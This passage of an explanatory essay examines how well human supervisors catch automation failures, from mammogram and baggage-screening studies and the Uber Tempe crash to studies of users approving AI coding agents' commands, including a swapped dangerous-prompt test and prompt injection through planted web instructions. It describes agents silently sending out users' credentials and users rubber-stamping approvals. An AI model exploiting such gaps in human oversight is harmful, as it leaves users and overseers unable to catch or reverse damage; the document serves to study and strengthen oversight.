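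The best evidence from a real workplace comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers mixed 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case during the work. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 test cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 test cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work were found by all six readers.

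The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. But they would probably try harder when they thought a real patient was involved, so motivation is unlikely to explain the result. They also raised fewer false alarms during normal work (20% against 27% in the laboratory), though that difference was not statistically significant. Fewer alarms, both correct and false, would fit the usual account of rare targets, in which people stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they call something a target.

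How often people spot a target seems to depend on how common that particular kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So users who often refuse a company agent's risky deletions might still miss a command that sends out passwords if they almost never see one.

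Some of these misses are motor errors, made because people who nearly always answer "nothing there" start to answer too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of the problem went away when participants could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people searching more complicated images, of the kind screeners see, still missed many rare targets when they could change their answers. An undo button would presumably let supervisors reverse some hasty approvals of an agent's actions, but not approvals of actions that can't be undone, such as sending out access keys.

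*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed, including a forced delay before people could answer and eye tracking that showed them which parts of the image they had not yet viewed. The failure of forced delays suggests that disabling an approval button for three seconds may not help. Better rewards help somewhat more. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more readily when those targets paid more than common ones, but target frequency still had the stronger effect.

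Planting targets to make them less rare has helped people find more of the real ones. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was adding bursts of frequent targets and telling people afterwards whether they had found them. It also increased false alarms. Becker's team had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. About half saw a burst of frequent targets halfway through the task, while the others saw planted targets scattered through it. The two methods worked about equally well. Compared with a session without planted targets, the students found more of the real ones, with no increase in false alarms, and on average took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that no target was present.

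In a later experiment, the students searched for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the probes contained it. Airports similarly project images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. A company could plant fake dangerous commands among its users' approval prompts, but Becker's results suggest that users would get better mainly at catching commands that resembled the fakes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted cases against the simpler technique of having two people read each image, and the planted cases gave no better sensitivity.

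### Bainbridge and the degree of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of automation" (1983) that these difficulties follow from how engineers divide the work. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but then ask a person to watch the automation and handle whatever they could not automate. That person rarely practises, so their skill fades, yet the situations left to them need the most skill. The best automatic systems, which hardly ever need help, may therefore require the most investment in operator training.

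Bainbridge cited vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "allow" is presumably even weaker evidence that someone is paying attention.

She also described a problem that attention cannot fix. If a computer makes the decisions because it handles more information faster than the operator, the operator cannot check them as they happen and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents, which produce plans, commands and text faster than a user can properly review. They also expect heavy use of agents to erode the skills needed for review.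 This erosion is less certain than the problem of volume, because this is a position paper and some of its evidence comes from other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing.

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments to compare systems by degree of automation, which rises as a system takes more responsibility and as it moves from gathering information to analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying it out. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises their finding that a higher degree of automation reduced people's workload and improved routine performance. But people also understood less of what was going on, and they performed worse when the automation failed and they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, by analogy with taller trees falling harder.

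Onnasch's team found that the losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. AI agents are well past that point. An approval prompt returns the last step to the user, but by then the agent has read the files, interpreted them and chosen the command. A user who wants to judge the command independently has to redo some of that work.

### The dispute over "complacency"

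Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency explains nothing. An investigator finds that an operator missed a failure and concludes that the operator was complacent, but the missed failure is the only evidence of complacency, so the claim can't be proved wrong. It also makes the accident sound like the result of a character defect, when the cause may be a design that gave the operator an impossible job.

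According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency require that a person monitored less than they should have and that this led to a failure. Yet researchers have often measured it only by whether, or how quickly, people detected the failure.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) made the related point that a person can miss a failure while monitoring exactly as they should. Someone responsible for many instruments has to divide their attention, and should look less often at the reliable ones. Suppose the best schedule is to check a certain gauge every ten minutes. If the gauge shows a fault for two minutes and then resets, an operator who follows the schedule will miss it four times out of five. To show that the operator was complacent, an experimenter would have to work out how often a person should look and then show that the operator looked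 less often. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models of monitoring with a similar basis, in which people attend to information according to its expected value and how hard it is to get.

The same reasoning can justify a developer who does not read approval prompts. In an invented example, reading one properly takes 20 seconds, which costs 50 cents at $90 an hour, and one prompt in 10,000 would leak something worth $4,000. Reading then saves at most 40 cents per prompt, which is less than it costs. If the leak would cost $40,000, reading saves up to $4 per prompt and is worth it. But if the company's customers bear $38,000 of that, the developer saves at most 20 cents and still has no selfish reason to read. A more robust agent makes dangerous prompts rarer, which further weakens the case for reading prompts.

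Defenders of the concept have responded by measuring how well people monitor automation separately from the results. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave people an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system and let them look up readings to verify each diagnosis. The experimenters knew which readings a full check required, so they could see who was checking too little even when the diagnosis was right. Participants skipped some of the necessary readings, but those who had seen wrong diagnoses in training skipped fewer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) similarly defended related concepts, such as trust and situation awareness, by arguing that researchers can measure them independently of the errors they are supposed to explain.

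This is a good answer to Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity but a weaker one to Moray and Inagaki, because fully checking every diagnosis may itself be excessive when the aid is reliable.

Someone setting a robustness requirement doesn't need to decide whether inattentive users are at fault. A command that leaks keys does the same damage whether the developer was careless or had sensibly decided that reading prompts wasn't worth the time, and both cases count towards the miss rate. Fault matters more to anyone trying to lower that rate. If users skip prompts for good reasons, reminding them to be careful will achieve little, and the company would do better to show fewer prompts or make dangerous ones quicker to recognise.

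### From laboratory figures to a catch rate

The catch rate can vary widely with conditions, even when the task is similar. The table shows some of these results as relaxation factors, 1/(1 − h).

| Experiment | Easier condition | Caught | Factor | Harder condition | Caught | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, engine gauges | Reliability varies | 82% | 5.6 | Reliability constant | 33% | 1.5 |
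| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, bag images | Tool in 50% of images | 93% | 14 | Tool in 1% of images | 70% | 3.3 |
| Evans and colleagues, mammograms | Cancer in 50% of cases | 88% | 8.3 | Cancer in about 1% of cases | 70% | 3.3 |
| Association for Psychological Science, screening game | Items seen over 1% of the time | 92% | 12.5 | Items seen under 0.15% of the time | 27% | 1.4 |

None of these percentages can be used to estimate how often an agent's supervisor would catch a harmful command. Spotting a gun in an X-ray or an abnormal gauge reading is a different skill from recognising a harmful command, and some commands are much harder to judge than others. The participants also had a clear idea of what to look for, which many users of an agent lack.

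The direction of the effects should carry over better than their size. Supervisors should have a higher catch rate if they have no other work to do, have recently seen the agent fail and still do part of the task by hand. Long sessions, an agent with a near-perfect record and hundreds of harmless prompts for each dangerous one should all lower it. A company could reasonably use these patterns to decide which users to worry about, but it would still have to measure their catch rate.

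The rare-target results complicate that measurement. If a tester shows people 20 prompts and half are dangerous, the test will probably overstate the share they catch in ordinary work. Suppose a company measured a catch rate of 88% this way and set its permitted s accordingly, but its users caught only 70% in ordinary work, as the radiologists did. The company would suffer two and a half times the harm it had planned for, or 25 harmful actions a year in the earlier example with a limit of 10.

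Testing at the natural rate avoids this but takes many prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting 100 dangerous ones means watching people answer a million. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to pass 100 mammograms through a busy hospital, even though they had raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. Researchers can keep dangerous prompts rare for each person with less effort by testing many people and showing each person only one dangerous prompt, after a long run of harmless ones.

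## Safety drivers in automated vehicle testing

Unlike the people in those experiments, a safety driver who misses a signal can hurt someone. Automated vehicle testing also shows how people perform as a fallback when they are trained for the role and most of the job is watching.

Uber employed 254 safety drivers, whom it called vehicle operators, for 40 test cars in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, they trained for at least three weeks. They practised on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated pedestrians, and the training covered people crossing outside a crosswalk. On the road, operators had to watch the traffic and the automated system, take control in an emergency, and record unusual events on a tablet. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break at least every four and a half hours. Four and a half hours is nine times as long as Bainbridge thought a motivated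 person could watch a display where little happens, although a road offers more to look at.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvo XC90s was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route. The operator had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, the automated system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. After a few more seconds she switched the system back on, and it drove from then on.

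Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her previous positions each time it changed the label, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators for that situation.

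| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
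| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when she takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

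The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Nothing blocked the view, and investigators found the street lighting sufficient. In a police re-enactment, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the NTSB's estimate is more useful. A quick look at the phone would have left time to stop, but the operator's last look lasted about five seconds, longer than the time available to respond.

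### Emergency braking left to the operator

Uber had limited how hard its system could brake. If avoiding a collision required braking beyond those limits, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the system applied it. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

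This design alerted the operator too late for her to stop. The NTSB estimated that she would have had to brake at full force about two seconds before impact. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and took another second to alert her. Earlier in the trip, she had taken three seconds to respond to an alert. At that pace, she would have needed a warning about five seconds before impact, soon after the system first detected something in the road.

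The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the automated system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no rule for choosing between conflicting brake commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system active, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, physically tested the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

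A safeguard that prevents 17 crashes in 20 has the same effect as a supervisor who catches 85% of them, and the brakes work whether or not anyone is looking at a phone. The figure applies only to variations of this one crash, so it is weak evidence about other hazards.

The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back an automatic manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system under development, but criticised Uber for removing layers of protection without adequately replacing them. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo on which brake command should take priority. The technical conflict was real, but Uber could have solved it before testing on public roads instead of choosing to rely on the operator.

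### The second operator and the earlier record

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One sat behind the wheel ready to take over, while the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

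The sole operator now occasionally had to look away from the road to record an event. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes how Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke its safety rules. With no colleague in the car to see an operator using a phone, the company had also lost its best chance of finding out.

A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The real number was probably higher, because supervisors checked so few recordings. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given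 her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. The test car hit something in only two. Once it struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and once it hit a parked car when the operator swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Vandals caused the other two incidents.

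This record could easily reassure both an operator and a manager. Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, thought it had, and argued that Uber removed the second operator out of the same complacency that affected the remaining one. But the record contained little information about fatal crashes. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Drivers in the United States average about one death per 100 million miles. Even at a hundred times that rate, a fleet would more often than not cover 560,000 miles without killing anyone.

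### The dispute over blame

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

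In *Death By Uber 4*, Green agrees with nearly all of this analysis but finds the conclusion astonishing. The investigators explained at length that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation and that Uber had put the operator in that position, yet they named the operator as the cause. Green suspects they followed a tradition in accident investigation of calling the event closest to the crash the "probable cause" and anything earlier a "contributing factor". Readers, however, take "cause" to mean blame. In Green's view, Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the death than the operator, who had only a few seconds to react.

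Green goes further and calls the operator's behaviour inevitable, which is hard to accept. Nobody could concentrate fully through 73 laps of the same road, but streaming a television show is a choice, and Uber's rules prohibited using a phone while driving. Uber could have predicted that some operators would make that choice, because it had already caught 18 of them using phones.

Only the operator was held legally responsible. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

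Public opinion seems to lean the same way. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, gave 250 people a short account of a crash in which a driver failed to take over after a sudden prompt from the car. Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver was attentive, or was distracted for a short or long time, either by choice or because their mind had wandered. Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less able to avoid the crash, but they did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer. The estimated rating of the manufacturer's responsibility was about 56 points below the driver's on a 100-point scale. Drivers whose minds had wandered received about as much blame as those who had chosen to read the news.

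A company that relies on human fallback may therefore escape much of the blame when the fallback fails, which weakens its incentive to build something better. NTSB addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. Whatever the words "probable cause" imply, the recommendations are remedies for a badly designed system. NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require safety reports from every company testing automated vehicles and to evaluate them, including how each company monitors its drivers. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It asked Uber to finish building a formal system for managing safety.

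### Watching the hazard without acting

The Tempe operator was not watching the road, but safety drivers may fail to prevent a crash even when they are. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a test-track study by researchers at Volvo Cars, 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car in three experiments. After 30 minutes, the car ahead changed lanes to reveal an obstacle that the automation would not avoid. Of the 76 participants in two of these experiments, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

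*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up for those 76 drivers in more detail. Hidden human control stood in for the automation, and a safety driver sat in the back seat. The test car followed another car at up to 70 km/h towards an obstacle, which was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Participants could see the obstacle briefly from about 11 seconds away, before the car ahead hid it again. It reappeared when they were about three seconds away, and the test car neither braked nor warned them.

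The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and intervene when necessary, and had given objects in the lane as an example of something the automation could not handle. The car displayed a reminder if a participant looked away too long or too often, and these reminders kept people's eyes on the road. Some participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but they crashed about as often as the others. Some of the participants who crashed never touched the wheel.

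The drivers who crashed had wrongly predicted what the car would do. Of these drivers, 95% said they had expected the automation to act, and 77% had not realised that they needed to act or had realised it too late. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. They gave these answers after the event, so some may have been explaining their behaviour with hindsight. Attention also mattered, because 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour.

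To stop a failure, a supervisor must look at it, realise they must act, and act in time. The catch rate is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. In this experiment, 72% of drivers avoided the obstacle, which corresponds to a relaxation factor of 3.6. With only 76 drivers, the true catch rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between about 61% and 81%.

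If a driver looks at the road 66% of the time, as the Tempe operator did, and responds in time to 72% of the hazards they see, they would catch about 48% of all hazards, for a relaxation factor of 1.9. Even if the driver always watched the road, the factor would rise only to 3.6. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because it combines figures from two unrelated settings and assumes that a hazard lasts no longer than a glance.

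Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either stop relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge. A person supervising an AI agent would make the equivalent mistake of deferring to the automation if they read a dangerous command in full and approved it because they assumed the agent had a good reason.

### Google's change of design

Google had taken the first of those options some years earlier. According to the company's 2015 account, its software was good enough by late 2012 for employees outside the project to try it on motorways. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage, that they must pay attention all the time, and that cameras in the car would record them. Even so, one employee turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone.

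Google decided that its eventual product would be a car that did not need passengers to take over, but it continued to use trained safety drivers for testing. It had not shown that supervision could never work. Still, some of these volunteers stopped supervising the system even though they knew that it was experimental and that someone could watch the recordings.

Other companies sold cars that depend on the driver. Sumwalt (2019), then chairman of the NTSB, told the US Senate in *Highly Automated Vehicles* that these systems were at least as urgent a concern as driverless cars. He said the agency had investigated four crashes between May 2016 and March 2019 in which Tesla's Autopilot was engaged, three of them fatal. The crashes show that the problem Google noticed among its own staff also occurs among customers, who have less training than safety drivers and usually have nobody checking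 on them. A crash rate can't be calculated from these cases without the number of miles driven.

### Changes to testing after Tempe

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The table compares its practices, as the NTSB describes them.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
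| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Driver-facing camera | Supervisors rarely checked the video | Chimes after several seconds of looking away and notifies a supervisor |
| Emergency braking | Delayed by a second, and withheld if it could only soften the impact | Immediate, even if it can only soften the impact |
| Volvo's own braking | Off | On |
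| Maximum speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Operators also had to complete at least 30 hours of further instruction, covering distraction, fatigue and emergency manoeuvres, and to requalify every year.

The first three changes are meant to raise the catch rate. The camera should prevent long glances like the one before the Tempe crash, but it cannot detect whether the driver understands that they need to act. In the Volvo experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of them still crashed. A second person could help with that if they are watching. Two people who each miss half of all hazards would together miss a quarter if their misses were independent. Analysts using LOPA would not assume such independence between two colleagues, and the passenger's main job was still to record events.

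The lower speed helps because even a slow response may then be fast enough. A car's braking distance rises with the square of its speed, so at 25 mph it is less than a third of what it is at 45 mph.

Uber improved the automation as well as the supervision. Its new software kept an object's history when the classification changed and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber was testing the fix on a crash it already knew about, so the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual hazard.

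SAE International, an engineering standards body, published an industry guideline for safety drivers, SAE J3018, in 2015. It covered how to train and oversee drivers, how to choose test routes and move gradually to harder ones, and when the driver or the system should end automated driving. The 2015 edition set no performance criteria or test procedures, so a company could follow it without measuring how often its drivers intervened in time.

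State rules varied. In guidance published in July 2018, Pennsylvania asked companies testing above 25 mph to use either two people or one with enhanced training, and to explain how they would deal with fatigue and inattention. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and all of them used two people. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, but by November 2019 it had not changed its rules for anyone else, so another company could still have tested there exactly as Uber had.

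### Robotaxis with and without monitors

Some companies have since removed the safety driver. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a public service with nobody at the wheel in the Phoenix area in 2020 and later expanded it to other cities. Its remote staff can send a car advice in ambiguous situations, but they do not stand ready to brake in an emergency. Tesla started its Austin service in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and Electrek reported that monitors were still riding in its cars there in early 2026.

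The crash rate of a supervised fleet reflects the car and the monitor together, while that of an unsupervised fleet reflects the car alone, so comparing the crash rates of fleets like these does not show how much a monitor helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet with monitors has 5 crashes per million miles and one without them has 10. If the monitors prevent 80% of the crashes that their cars would otherwise have, those cars would have 25 per million miles on their own. The unsupervised fleet's automation would then be two and a half times as safe, even though that fleet has twice as many crashes.

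Waymo's researchers have compared tens of millions of driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found substantially fewer crashes with injuries in the driverless vehicles. This is evidence that a fleet can be safe without on-board supervisors if the automation is good enough. It does not show how much safety a supervisor would have added, because the comparison did not include supervised automated vehicles.

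Crash rates also depend on roads, speeds, weather, traffic and other drivers. In 33 of Uber's 37 earlier incidents, another vehicle hit the test car. A fleet that drives mostly on busy streets could have many such crashes even if its automation and safety drivers are both excellent.

The number of times monitors take over is an imperfect guide to the catch rate because it leaves out failures they didn't notice and includes many takeovers that were merely cautious. To find out which takeovers prevented a crash, a company has to simulate what the car would have done next. California requires companies to report how often automated driving ends during tests, whether the driver or the system ends it. NTSB, citing Koopman and Osyk, noted that this requirement could encourage a company to make its system wait longer before disengaging, which would improve the reported figure but make the test more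 dangerous.

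## How often people catch an AI agent's dangerous actions

Researchers can safely test whether people catch an AI agent's dangerous actions, because the software can show the user a dangerous command without running it. Several teams have run this test or a similar one. The catch rates compared below range from 5% to 60%, and seem to depend mostly on what people had to spot and how many harmless requests surrounded it.

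### Anthropic's swapped prompt

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, with no real project at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

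Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Testers missed 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% later, so the same agent would do about 14% more harm late in a session. This barely changes how resistant to manipulation the agent needs to be, because testers caught few dangerous commands even at the start.

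But the 13.6% average probably overstates the protection in long sessions. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, while in ordinary use most of the prompts in a long session come late. If a session has 200 prompts, and the user catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 and 5% after that, the session average is 8%.

Some of the refusals may also have had little to do with danger. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work. If the testers refused harmless prompts at about the same rate, then after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so this can't be confirmed.

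The study avoids the main flaw of many laboratory tests, since each person saw a single dangerous prompt among many harmless ones. It is less clear how well the result carries over to real work. The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer whose own access keys were at risk might read more carefully. But people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. The study also covered only one kind of danger, an obviously harmful command, and people would presumably catch fewer harmful commands that looked routine.

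The comparison between early and late prompts is also less reliable if the vendor did not choose the position of the swapped prompt at random, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Approvals and rejections in ordinary work

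Users approve 97% of prompts, and that rate may have risen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, according to Anthropic, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them.

Agents ask users to approve plans far less often than commands, and a plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. A user who rejects a plan may simply prefer another approach, without having found anything dangerous. Reading plans is also a limited defence against prompt injection, because an agent may write its plan before it reads the page with the planted instructions. In the .env example, the plan would have been to install the payment library, and the developer would have been right to approve it.

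Many users have also chosen to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets at least some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. By another count, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures predate the change of default in August 2026.

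If a user has a broad rule that allows Python, they will see no prompt when planted instructions make the agent run a harmful Python script. Sessions that start without prompts already limit the catch rate to at most 75%. These rules must lower that limit further, but Anthropic's categories overlap too much to calculate how far.

### Neglect or another way of supervising

Users who skip prompts may still be supervising in other ways. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of Claude Code sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's interpretation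 is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Interviews with developers suggest that some people who pay less attention to approval prompts still supervise the agent in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, and 52% said they check the result once it has finished. Some of the people Salerno's team interviewed paid less attention to prompts because the agent ran in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. Others gave blanket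 approval but kept credentials and certain commands off-limits.

The interruption figures are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. A new user can refuse a bad step when the agent asks for approval, but someone who has turned off approval prompts can only interrupt. The interruption rate could therefore rise even if experienced users paid less attention overall. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). None of the reasons The Decoder lists is specifically about stopping a dangerous action, although some corrections may have stopped one.

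Steering of this kind improves an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which agents performed better with a person involved than on their own. But leaking a file takes about a second, and interrupting the agent afterwards can't get the file back.

How much harm a later review can undo varies widely. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the cases where they could tell whether the user recovered, 31% were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. Of the cases where they could tell whether the user had noticed, 8% had gone unnoticed, typically because the agent had silently sent out the user's credentials. People are more likely to report dramatic losses than small ones, so these percentages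 don't describe agents' mistakes in general.

Whether automatic approval is neglectful therefore depends on the type of failure. If the agent rewrites the wrong function, someone who reviews the changes afterwards may do as well as someone who approves each step. If it sends out access keys, the catch rate in an automatically approved session is close to zero, however carefully the user reads the changes later. Supervisors who approve actions automatically will catch errors and attacks at different rates, so their inattention can change which of the two a company should work on first.

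### Reviewing finished code

People who do review finished work miss many of its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in the last two it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

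Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, but in 23 cases they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. They misread that evidence five times, and four times they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

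One task shows why generic checks fail. The agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds. The supplied example did not expose the error. To catch it, someone had to think of testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task but only 8% in the hardest one. Advanced programmers fixed more than beginners (57% versus 17%), although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect, so a company's heaviest users are not necessarily its best supervisors.

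Seeing a recent failure seemed to help participants catch defects, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is weak evidence because the second group had only six people, but it fits the laboratory finding that people monitor automation better when they see it fail. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results, though practice could account for some of that.

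The defects in this study were ordinary errors, and an attack could be harder to find. Asking the agent to check its own work helps little if someone has manipulated it.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) tested human supervision against dark patterns, which are website designs that deliberately push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others by watching a recording of it at work. They could pause the recording, or skip it if they disagreed with what Operator was doing.

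Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results table shows that participants avoided the manipulation more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. In the four tied tasks, everyone avoided it under both conditions, so no improvement was possible.

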